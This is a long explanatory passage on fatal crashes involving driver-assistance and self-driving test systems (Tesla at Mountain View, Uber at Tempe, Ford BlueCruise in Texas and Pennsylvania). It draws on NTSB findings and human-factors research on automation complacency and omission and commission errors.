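On March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on steered out of its lane on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier. The driver, a 38-year-old Apple engineer named Walter Huang, died of his injuries. Four days before the crash, he had texted a friend that Autopilot had almost done the same thing at the same place. The car itself created the danger in this crash, whereas at Williston and Delray Beach a truck crossed the path of a car that was keeping to its lane.

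### The last six seconds

Huang was driving to work in the second lane from the left. At the junction with State Route 85, the leftmost lane becomes an exit, separated from Huang's lane by a gore, a triangle of pavement between white lines where nobody is supposed to drive. The gore was 630 feet long, had no markings inside its borders and ended at the barrier. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the approach from data stored in the car.

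| Time before impact | Distance to barrier | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 seconds | More than 560 feet | The Tesla followed another car at about 65 mph, 83 feet behind it. |
| 5.9 seconds | 560 feet | Autosteer turned the wheel slightly to the left, towards the gore. The car detected no force from the driver's hands from then on. |
| 3.9 seconds | 375 feet | The Tesla was fully inside the gore. It no longer detected a car ahead and began to speed up from 62 mph. |
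| 0 | 0 | The Tesla hit the barrier at 71 mph. Neither the car nor the driver had braked. |

The line between Huang's lane and the gore had faded along the first half of the gore, while the line on the far side was easier to see. Tesla's engineers thought the software had briefly lost track of the lane, or picked up the stronger line on the far side, or both. The NTSB could not establish the exact reason. The sun was shining towards the camera, but investigators who drove the route a few days later could still see the lines.

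Huang had set the cruise control to 75 mph, and only the car in front had kept the Tesla at a lower speed. That car continued down the highway, so the Tesla no longer detected a vehicle ahead and accelerated. In a similar crash two months earlier in Culver City, California, the vehicle ahead of a Tesla changed lanes to avoid a parked fire truck, and the Tesla sped up and hit the truck at 31 mph. The Tesla's driver reported no injuries. At Mountain View, the collision warning and emergency braking did not react because Tesla had designed them to detect vehicles, not barriers.

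A crash cushion at the end of the barrier should have folded up and slowed the car gradually, but a Toyota Prius had crushed it 11 days earlier and the state had not yet replaced it. The Prius had been going faster than Huang's Tesla, and its driver survived. The NTSB concluded that Huang would most likely have survived too if the cushion had been working. Vehicles had hit the cushion at least five times in the previous three years. Most of them probably had no automatic steering, so human drivers seem to have had trouble at the split too.

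### The phone and the steering wheel

When the car crashed, a multiplayer strategy game was open in the foreground on Huang's phone. In the eleven and a half minutes before the crash, the phone used about 204 kilobytes of data a minute, almost exactly the NTSB's estimate for online play. On each of the four previous days, Huang also had the game open while commuting with Autopilot on. It isn't clear from the logs whether he was holding the phone, and his wife said he never played while driving. Even so, the evidence of distraction is much stronger than in the Williston crash, where investigators inferred it mainly from the driver's failure to react.

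The steering-wheel sensor, the car's only measure of attention, made Huang seem fairly attentive. It detected force on the wheel for about 66 percent of the time that Autopilot was on, compared with 1 percent at Williston, and for 57 percent of the last minute. The car had displayed two messages about his hands earlier in the trip, one of which escalated to a sound, but it gave none in the final 15 minutes. In those conditions, it would have displayed another only after three minutes without detecting his hands.

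The NTSB concluded that the crash probably happened because Autopilot's limitations led it to steer the car into the gore, and because Huang did not respond, as he was distracted, probably by the game, and relied too much on Autopilot. The NTSB also found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring had contributed by facilitating his "complacency and inattentiveness".

### A fault he knew about

Huang's family and a friend told investigators that Autopilot had steered towards the gore many times. A text message Huang sent before the crash supports their account, which matters because grieving relatives may have reasons to blame the car. In the NTSB's translation from Chinese, he wrote on March 19 that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The car's data contain a matching event from that morning and another from February 27. The data include no locations, so the NTSB worked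 out the place from his usual route and timing. On both days Huang had his hands on the wheel and steered back within two seconds.

The same reaction would have saved him on March 23. Two seconds after Autosteer turned the wheel, the car was still 375 feet from the barrier. Even if he had looked up later, he could have stopped in time by starting to brake hard (at 8 metres per second squared) as late as about two seconds before impact. He knew about the fault and had the skill and time to deal with it.

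He therefore seems not to have overestimated the car at that place. He was also better informed than most owners. His wife said that he watched videos about Autopilot in his spare time, and he belonged to an online group for Model X owners. He had little reason to think that Tesla had fixed the problem. His car had last received new software on March 12, a week before the event he texted about. Tesla then tried 13 times to send a newer version, but the car's connection was too poor.

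He may still have overestimated how often the car would handle the split correctly. The NTSB reviewed 15 days of data from his morning commute and found the fault on two of them. If he used Autopilot there on most of those days, he usually passed safely, and he could have come to expect a safe pass even though he knew the car might veer. Or he may have overestimated his own ability to correct the car in time. He also had the game open at some point during the drive on March 19, and he still corrected the steering in time that day.

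A simpler explanation is that a driver absorbed in a game can know that the car veers at the Route 85 exit and still not notice the exit coming up. This would make the crash a failure of attention, with little or no over-trust involved. Skitka's students had also relied on an aid that they underrated, but Huang had a more specific reason for caution, and his life was at stake.

People can fail to guard against a known fault even when they notice it happening. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023) describes a simulator experiment in which a partly automated car braked for no reason. Drivers could override the braking by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 did not. The researchers had given 16 of the drivers information like that in real owner's manuals. Only seven drivers succeeded, so at least nine of the 16 informed drivers failed.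 Reading about an override evidently does little to prepare drivers to use it, especially when it means accelerating in an emergency.

After the crash, Tesla added an alert that triggers immediately when the software detects unusual lane lines and the driver's hands are off the wheel. The NTSB could not say whether this would have prevented the crash. The agency also asked phone makers to lock distracting functions by default while a vehicle is moving. Such a lock could have helped Huang regardless of what he believed about Autopilot.

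### Omission, commission or something else

Huang's error can be called an omission because the car failed without alerting him to the failure and he did not respond. This also fits how Skitka scored her experiment, since Huang received no directive and made no response.

But the car also made a wrong decision and carried it out, and Huang let it continue although the lines on the road contradicted it. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine on a computer's advice makes a commission error, so it seems odd to call it an omission error when the computer shuts the engine down itself and the pilot lets it. Mosier and colleagues mention flight computers that carry out decisions, which gives this argument some support.

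The weakness of the argument is that people can accept an action only if they know about it. If Huang was looking at his phone, he did not accept the steering movement any more than a sleeping passenger accepts a wrong turn. The Volvo test drivers who let their car drift into the next lane are a better example of commission, provided they were watching it drift.

Failing to correct a machine's own wrong action is arguably also a third category of error. Skitka could test students without an aid on the same events, but there is no equivalent comparison for Mountain View, because the car would not have made that turn without Autosteer.

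Correcting a machine can also be harder than responding to an outside hazard. In another part of the simulator study, the car drifted into the oncoming lane on a bend, which the researchers had found real cars could do. None of the 32 drivers controlled the situation safely. They took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to react by steering, partly because they first had to move their hands to the wheel. Accident investigators normally expect someone driving manually to react in 0.6 to 1.2 seconds.

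A third category would still not explain why a driver failed to correct the car. It would group Huang, who probably did not see his car veer, with drivers who felt their car brake and did not override it.

The crash fits the original definition of omission better than that of commission. Skitka's commission errors require a directive or warning for someone to follow, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes this kind of error as acting on incorrect advice. Autosteer gave Huang no advice. Calling the steering error an omission stretches the definition, because the problem that the automation failed to detect was its own mistake. The definition covers the barrier without stretching, because the car did not detect it and Huang did not respond to it.

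### A study that counted both errors

In *Mind Over Matter* (2025), Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson counted omission and commission errors on a public highway near Gothenburg, Sweden. Sixteen people drove a Volvo with a Level 2 system and a simulated Level 3 system, in which a person hidden in the back did the driving. The researchers recorded two omission errors, 37 commission errors and 25 cases of mode confusion, in which drivers were wrong or unsure about which system was on.

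The researchers defined omission and commission errors differently from Skitka, so these numbers do not show that commission errors in her sense are common in cars. Their omission errors were failures to act when the car prompted the driver, for example to take over, whereas Skitka's arise because the machine gives no prompt. Their commission errors were any wrong or unnecessary actions, such as trying to switch on the Level 3 system where it was unavailable, even if the car had given no wrong directive. All 37 of these errors came from only five drivers. Huang's error would fit neither of the researchers' definitions, since he took no action and the car had not prompted him to take any.

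The study is more informative about where drivers' mistakes come from. Novakazi and colleagues had explained both systems beforehand, but some drivers relied instead on what they had read about other cars or knew from their own. One driver wanted to use the Level 3 system in the city because of something they had read, although the researchers had said it was only for certain highways. This is over-trust in the strict sense, and a redesigned display did not eliminate it.

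### Following directions into danger

Satellite navigation provides much clearer examples of commission errors, because the device gives an instruction and the driver follows it. *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (Lin, Kuehl et al., 2017) covers 158 serious incidents involving navigation devices, collected from news reports. Forty-five of the incidents were fatal, and 52 people died in total.

In one case, a Canadian couple chose the "shortest path" their device offered across rural Nevada, which led them onto a little-maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. Another driver, who survived, ended up in a swamp and explained, "This was the road it told me to take". Both cases fit Skitka's definition fairly well, since the drivers followed bad directions when the road should have made them doubtful.

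Other cases are less clear. One driver, told to take the first left at a roundabout, turned up a freeway exit ramp at night and died. The device presumably meant the first legal left, so the driver may have misunderstood an ambiguous instruction. Many of the deaths did not result from following directions. Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, including one in which a driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. That leaves about two dozen fatal incidents that might involve commission errors, but Lin and colleagues do not say how many did.

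Of the incidents that could be classified, 78 percent involved drivers from outside the area. These drivers have less local knowledge to check the directions against, so it is often reasonable for them to follow the directions. But people also ignore evidence in plain view. The Swiss National Science Foundation's article *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos* describes a steep gravel road in Herisau that is closed to vehicles. Cars and delivery trucks keep getting stuck there because their drivers follow the device instead of the signs.

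A small change in the design of a lane-change feature can turn one type of driver error into another. If the car proposes moving left and waits for confirmation, a driver who agrees without checking the mirror when another car is alongside makes a commission error. In April 2019 Tesla introduced an option that let drivers give permission once, after which the car changed lanes on its own unless they intervened. With that option on, a driver who doesn't check the mirror makes an omission error like Huang's, failing to stop the car's wrong action. *Tesla’s Automatic Lane Changing Requires Significant Driver Intervention* found that the feature performed far worse than a human driver, though this finding came from Consumer Reports' own tests, not from fatal crashes.

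The evidence for fatal commission errors is much weaker than the evidence for fatal omissions. At Williston, Delray Beach and Mountain View, investigators could establish from the cars' data that the drivers had not responded. None of those drivers was carrying out a wrong instruction. The main evidence for commission errors is a collection of news stories, which tend to over-represent deaths and rarely establish what the driver saw or believed. Nobody knows how many such errors go unreported. Lin and colleagues used newspapers because the police forces and US safety agencies they contacted had no database of these incidents.

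### The family's lawsuit

Huang's family sued Tesla in April 2019. They argued that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had exaggerated what it could do, leading owners to believe they did not have to stay vigilant. Their lawyer accused the company of "beta testing its Autopilot software on live drivers" (Fortune, *Tesla sued over fatal crash blamed on alleged Autopilot malfunction*, 2019). Tesla argued that Huang had been distracted.

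His text message could have helped either side, because it was evidence both that the car had a recurring fault and that Tesla's publicity had not convinced him that Autopilot was safe at that junction. The jury would not have seen the NTSB's conclusions, because US law bars the use of the agency's reports in lawsuits for damages.

Tesla settled the case in April 2024, the day before the trial was due to start, for a sum not disclosed in court filings, according to Fortune's *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024). Axios' *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot crash lawsuit* (2024) reported that this appeared to be the first time Tesla had settled a case over its semi-autonomous driving software.

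## Tempe, 2018: a paid safety operator and a pedestrian's death

On the night of March 18, 2018, five days before Walter Huang's crash, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber paid Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator in the driver's seat, to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake. Unlike the Tesla drivers, who supervised their cars during their own trips, she was there only to supervise, so if training, rules and wages can keep a person watching, they should have done so here.

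Uber had added its own sensors and software to the car, a Volvo XC90. Uber intended the car to drive without supervision on routes the company had mapped, which would make it a Level 4 vehicle. But the software was still in development and made mistakes, so Vasquez had much the same task as a Level 2 driver.

### From detection to impact

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and video. The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane of a dry, lit street. Herzberg was walking from the median on the car's left towards the curb on its right, at a point with no crosswalk.

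| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | – | – | Vasquez looked down. |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | The radar detected Herzberg, 350 feet away. |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | The car came out of a curve, 243 feet away. |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane | |
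| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it. |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around was no longer possible. A one-second delay began. |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Vasquez looked up. |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The delay ended and an alert sounded. |
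| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Vasquez turned the wheel, at 39 mph. |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions. Each time the type changed, the software discarded those positions, so it could not detect that the object was moving steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it classified her as a stationary object and planned to pass to her right, the side she was walking towards.

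### Why the car neither braked nor gave a useful warning

Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When avoiding a collision required hard braking, the software therefore waited one second to check the hazard or let the operator take over. It gave no alert at the start of that second. If it could no longer avoid the collision by the end, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

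The limits on braking probably mattered more than the delay. Uber had capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and made it build up gradually. When the delay began, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, a car that started braking at once within those limits would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, instead of 39. Braking as hard as the tires allowed would have stopped the car in about 68 feet, just short of her.

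Volvo had equipped the XC90 with collision warning and emergency braking systems that could recognise pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's engineers set these systems to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from the two companies' systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its systems on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

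Volvo assumed perfect sensors in the simulation and had designed the pedestrian braking for speeds up to 43 mph, so the simulation probably overstates the braking's performance a little. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-enacted the crash with a real XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and found that the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking should take priority, which it could presumably have done before.

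Vasquez therefore got her only alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on it. An alert at the start of the delay would also have come too late to prevent the crash, since even a quick driver needs more than half a second to react. According to Volvo's simulation, its own warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, just about enough time for someone to look up and brake hard.

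The operator's failure to respond was an omission error in Mosier and colleagues' wider sense, because the software did not inform her. It fits Skitka's narrower definition less well, because the software had been tracking something for more than five seconds without alerting her.

### Where the operator was looking

In Tempe, a camera filmed the operator's face, whereas investigators at Williston had to infer inattention from the driver's failure to act. In the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone before setting off. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road as the crash but one lap earlier. In the three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

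According to a streaming service's records, a television show was playing on Vasquez's account for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators noted unusual events, but its data show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

An attentive person could have prevented the crash. Investigators who visited the street at the same hour could see much further than the car's video suggests, in which Herzberg appears out of the dark only about two seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking. This slightly understates the time available, because it subtracts the 2.1 seconds that a full stop takes from the time to impact, although a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. Based on distance, the driver could have started braking as late as about 1.2 seconds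 before impact, which allows 2.7 to 4.4 seconds.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert because the software was disengaging, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. She responded to an event the car announced and later missed one it did not, which is as close as a single crash comes to Skitka's comparison of events with and without a message. It is only one case, though, and she may have been watching the road when the alert sounded.

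There is little sign that the safety operator over-trusted the car. She had learned about the software's limitations in training, and she and other operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. She may still have thought the car would handle them, but the evidence doesn't show that she did.

### Why training and pay did not help

Uber's training lasted at least three weeks. On a closed course, trainees practised scanning for pedestrians, represented by motorised dummies, and anticipating danger. They also learned to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. A course full of staged hazards gives people something to look for every few minutes, but the job was to repeat the same 11-mile loop, which Vasquez had completed 73 times with the software driving.

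More experience would probably not have helped. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it.

Vasquez's pay did not depend on how well she watched the road. Uber gave her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. The company almost never checked whether she was paying attention, so it had little basis for rewarding it.

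### Whether "complacency" explains anything

The NTSB called Vasquez's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". In a separate statement, its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, asked why anyone would behave like this. He noted that she had made the same trip 73 times successfully and answered, "Automation complacency!" Psychologists had been arguing for years about whether complacency explains such behavior.

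The main experimental support comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people took part in two flight-simulation experiments, handling tracking and fuel management while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine detected only some malfunctions, and participants had to notice when it missed one. In some conditions, its detection rate stayed either high or low throughout four 30-minute sessions. In others, the rate switched between low and high every ten minutes.

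After about 20 minutes, people whose automation performed consistently were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied. The consistent conditions included one routine that was consistently poor, so a good record can't be the whole reason people stop checking, and steady performance, good or bad, may be enough.

When monitoring was the only task in the experiment, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automated routine was. By that result, Vasquez should have done well, because she had little to do except monitor, but she brought a competing task with her. The experiment is still relevant, because people who monitor for hours rather than 30 minutes at a time may look for a second task out of boredom, although it did not test that possibility.

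Earlier, in 1989, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, had published an experiment on complacency. People watched simulated air traffic, with or without a computer meant to detect possible conflicts between aircraft. The experimenters expected people to detect conflicts less efficiently when they had a computer that occasionally failed, but the results did not support this.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more basic objection in 2000. Someone with several things to watch has to divide their attention, and even the best possible schedule for checking them leaves gaps in which they can miss a failure. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To show complacency, a researcher needs a standard for how often the person should have looked and evidence that they looked less often. The NTSB cites Moray and Inagaki's paper in its discussion of complacency but does not mention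 this objection.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply such a standard. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation and finds that the best way is the same however reliable the automation is. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the other participants, as the complacency account predicts. But their monitoring improved over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it worse.

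Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticized the concept of complacency itself, using it as their main example of a "folk model". They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts, that nobody can prove them false, and that people easily stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover. They wanted researchers to focus less on uncertain states of mind and more on what people do.

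In their 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you). They argued that many experiments support each concept, that researchers can measure it through behavior, physiology and self-reports, and that it is distinct from performance. They also rejected the claim that such concepts are unfalsifiable. Complacency is not one of the three, so their arguments apply to it only by extension, but it can meet the same standard if researchers measure where people look separately from what they miss.

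Eye tracking makes that possible. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored automated displays that were 70, 85 or 95 percent reliable. They divided their attention roughly equally among the displays, and their ability to detect failures hardly changed with reliability. This does not fit well with the NTSB's statement that better automation makes operators more likely to become complacent, although a car may go far longer without a failure than a display that is right 95 percent of the time. People overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, which fits the pattern of omission errors better.

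Vasquez's behavior meets Moray and Inagaki's criterion for complacency, because she looked at the road too little by any reasonable standard. Uber required operators to monitor the road continuously. The street also gives a rough minimum for how often a driver needed to look. Once the car was out of the curve, a driver had about 2.7 seconds to start braking. If reacting takes 1.2 seconds, anyone who looked away for more than about 1.5 seconds at the wrong moment could not stop in time. Vasquez repeatedly looked away for at least twice that long.

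Dekker and Hollnagel make the stronger case on whether "complacency" explains her behavior. The video shows that she missed Herzberg because she was looking at her phone. Calling her complacent adds the claim that she was looking at it because she had learned from the car's record that she could. Comparing her first loops with her last could test this. If she had watched the road closely in her first weeks and less closely each month, the claim would gain support. If she had streamed television from the start, boredom or the lack of supervision would be a better explanation. The NTSB's published gaze figures cover only the trip that ended in the crash. Her attention did not simply wear down during that trip, since the show was already playing before the car reached a public road.

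Landsberg also wrote "Automation complacency!" after describing Uber's decision to do without a second operator. Uber said it made the decision because it wanted to run more cars. Landsberg thus applied the term to both a bored employee and a staffing plan, which stretches it in the way that Dekker and Hollnagel described.

They go too far, though, in calling the idea unfalsifiable, because the FAA's experimenters made a prediction and it failed. The idea is reasonably well supported as a forecast about groups, at least for people who have something else to do. An employer can use it to predict that some of its operators will stop watching, even if an investigator can't use it to explain why a particular one did.

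### What Uber left to one person

Uber had good reason to expect operators to use their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its phone ban. Its policy was to dismiss violators, but it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It caught these 18 even though, managers told the NTSB, they seldom watched video from the cameras facing the operators, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had ever reviewed a recording of Vasquez.

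Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet, which made taking notes easier, and gave both jobs to one person. Fortune (2019) pointed out that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car.

The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator took away a safeguard. A second operator might not have seen Herzberg, since Skitka's pairs of students missed as many events as students working alone. But those students had no show to distract them, and a colleague in the next seat would more likely have helped by making it hard for Vasquez to stream one for 40 minutes.

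Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations managed safety as an extra duty, without experience in safety management. The company also did not consistently follow its own rules. Its policy was to test operators for drugs before hiring them, at random and after crashes, but it never tested Vasquez, even after Herzberg's death. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the operators' job would be.

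When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. On the night of the crash, such a system would have reacted when Vasquez looked away for 26.5 seconds on the first lap, more than 23 minutes before the car reached Herzberg. Uber already had a camera pointing at Vasquez but had no software or person to check the picture.

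### The probable cause and the prosecution

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively and not taking adequate measures against complacency, and it attributed these failings to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Her blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, which may have affected her judgment. A brick path across the median also looked like a place to walk, although signs there directed pedestrians to the crosswalk.

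Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded not guilty (DW, *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash*, 2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023). A conviction for negligent homicide would have meant at least a year in prison. Under the plea agreement, the endangerment charge would become a misdemeanor if she completed probation (KTNV, *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*). Prosecutors did not charge Uber.

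One argument against the prosecution is that it judged Vasquez as if she had been driving an ordinary car, when she was supervising an automated one. A driver who watches television in an ordinary car soon drifts out of the lane, and the fright usually makes them stop watching. Vasquez could look away for 26 seconds and nothing happened. It takes less recklessness to fall into a habit that seems harmless. The NTSB's calculation has the same limitation, because it shows what an attentive driver could have done but not how attentive a conscientious operator would still be after 73 loops.

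This would be a strong defence for an operator whose mind had wandered, but it is weaker for Vasquez because she set up the phone before the drive, her employer banned phones, and Arizona law forbids watching a screen while driving. A reasonable supervisor would not have set up the phone. The argument is more damaging to Uber, which relied on her as its main protection in an emergency but made no serious attempt to find out whether she was watching the road.

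## San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024: hands-free driving into stopped cars

Within eight days in early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in BlueCruise's hands-free mode hit stopped vehicles at more than 70 mph, and three people died. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away. Unlike Uber's test car in Tempe, BlueCruise has software that checks the camera's picture of the driver. In hands-free mode it relies on the driver's gaze, which should be a better guide to attention than the steering-wheel force Tesla's system measured in the Williston and Mountain View crashes. Ford's software classified the driver as attentive for the last five seconds before each crash.

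### San Antonio: twelve seconds of clear view

At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10, following directions on the car's screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane ahead of him. The NTSB could not establish why, but the Honda's driver, who died in the crash, had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the Texas legal limit, which may have been the reason.

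The road was straight, dry and lit, and a driver could see the Honda from 1,300 feet away. A woman driving ahead of the Ford came upon the Honda suddenly but changed lanes in time. Neither she nor the Ford driver remembered any lights on the Honda. But police video taken after the crash shows a hazard light flashing, and damage to a bulb filament shows that a brake or parking light was on at impact.

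The table combines the NTSB's data with distances calculated from the Ford's speed of 74.7 mph, or about 110 feet per second.

| Time before impact | Distance to the Honda | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 29 seconds | – | The car sounded a first alert because the driver was looking away from the road. |
| 12 seconds | 1,300 feet | The Honda came into view. |
| 8 seconds | 880 feet | The car sounded a second alert. |
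| 5 to 0 seconds | 550 feet or less | The driver looked back and forth between the screen and the road. |
| 2.1 seconds | 230 feet | Hard braking (at 8 metres per second squared) could still just have stopped the car. |

Each alert meant that the driver had been looking away for at least five seconds straight. When the second alert came, he must therefore have been looking away since before the Honda came into view, and had missed the first four seconds in which he could have seen it. The alert still left him almost six seconds in which to start braking, and he looked up, but only briefly.

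In the last five seconds he glanced at the road three times, between looks at the screen that lasted 1 to 1.6 seconds each. The NTSB gives his total time looking at the road as no more than 0.4 seconds in one place and about 1 second in another. The second figure is more likely, because the camera system recorded his gaze every 0.2 seconds and three glances would register as at least 0.6 seconds. The 0.4 seconds is probably the length of the longest glance. His final glance lasted 0.2 seconds and ended with the impact.

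Even a driver who is looking at a stopped car needs a moment to realise that it isn't moving. On a dark, quiet highway, the main clue is that the car appears to grow. Its apparent size doubles whenever the distance halves, so the Honda would have taken about six seconds to double in size after it came into view, and three more to double again. A car travelling at the Ford's own speed would have stayed the same size. During a 0.2-second glance three seconds before impact, the Honda would have grown by about 7 percent, which is a small difference to notice in that time.

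People also miss more hazards when they don't expect them. The NTSB cites laboratory experiments in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. They could detect most hazards in less than half a second when half the clips contained one, but missed 57 percent when only one clip in a hundred did, even though the hazards were sudden and obvious. The NTSB also cites a driving-simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens. Drivers who had looked inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds on average to respond to a hazard, and never crashed. Those who had looked inside for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds, and some crashed.

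The driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Two weeks later he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, though he might have glanced at the screen. The gaze data contradict him, but he may have been sincere. He had looked up repeatedly, and the car had not alerted him in the last five seconds. If he took the lack of an alert as a sign that he was watching the road enough, he made an omission error about his own attention as well as about the Honda.

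The NTSB concluded that he had relied too much on BlueCruise. The evidence for over-reliance is good, because someone steering for himself could hardly have looked away for five seconds at 75 mph, twice in half a minute, without drifting out of his lane. Whether he over-trusted the car is less clear. He had bought it new and driven it almost 12,000 miles, and the NTSB thought he understood what BlueCruise could and could not do. But Ford had not told owners everything they needed to know about stopped vehicles, so he may have understood the system in general and still been wrong about how it would respond to them.

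### Philadelphia: alcohol, speed and a phone

A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, a Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72 mph and pushed it into the Prius. Both men died. One was standing beside the cars and the other was getting out.

The crash happened in a work zone with a speed limit of 45 mph. The Ford's driver, a 23-year-old woman, told police that she had been drinking and that the car was in "auto drive". The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol level at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test also detected cannabis. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending in March 2026, according to Spotlight PA (2026).

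Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the car had alerted her to look at the road. For the last five seconds, the camera system recorded her as looking at the windscreen and classified her as attentive with high confidence. But it also saved one photograph from two seconds before impact, which shows her with her eyes open and her arms resting on the steering wheel. In her left hand, between her face and the road, she is holding a dark object that looks like a phone.

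Her phone records show no call or text at that moment. Investigators couldn't examine the phone, so they don't know whether she was using an app. The NTSB considered phone use likely, but she may have been looking past the phone at the road and been too drunk to respond. Neither the photograph nor the gaze data rules that out.

The driver had been drinking, so it is hard to say how much over-reliance contributed to the crash. Drunk drivers also crash without automation, and about 30 percent of US road deaths between 2020 and 2023 occurred in crashes involving alcohol impairment. The NTSB inferred over-reliance from the earlier alert and from the way she seemed to hold her phone, in a position that would not trigger another alert. But people also hold phones above the wheel in cars that have no camera watching the driver. The car was registered to someone with the same surname, and the NTSB,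 which did not interview her, could not determine how familiar she was with BlueCruise.

Automation probably made it easier for the driver to use her phone. The crash happened on a long bend, and a driver steering round it would have had to keep looking up. Her phone use there is evidence that she relied on the car to steer, but it shows little about what she expected the car to do about a stopped vehicle. A drunk driver might also switch on the automation because of the alcohol, hoping that the car would compensate, but nobody has established whether she did so.

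Attention that faded during a long period of monitoring can't explain the crash. She had joined the highway 3.4 miles earlier, roughly three minutes at her speed, and hands-free mode had started only 86 seconds before impact, according to the car's records. The Tesla driver at Delray Beach had also switched Autopilot on just before he crashed.

Even a sober, attentive driver might also have been unable to stop in time from her speed. The bend and a slight crest limited the view of the Elantra to 524 feet, or about five seconds at 71 mph. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford may have hidden the Elantra for part of that time, before it swerved around the stopped vehicles, lost control and hit the barriers. Hard braking would have stopped the Ford in time only if it began at least about two seconds before impact. At that point, the Ford's sensors were tracking what was probably the Genesis, by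 then in the next lane.

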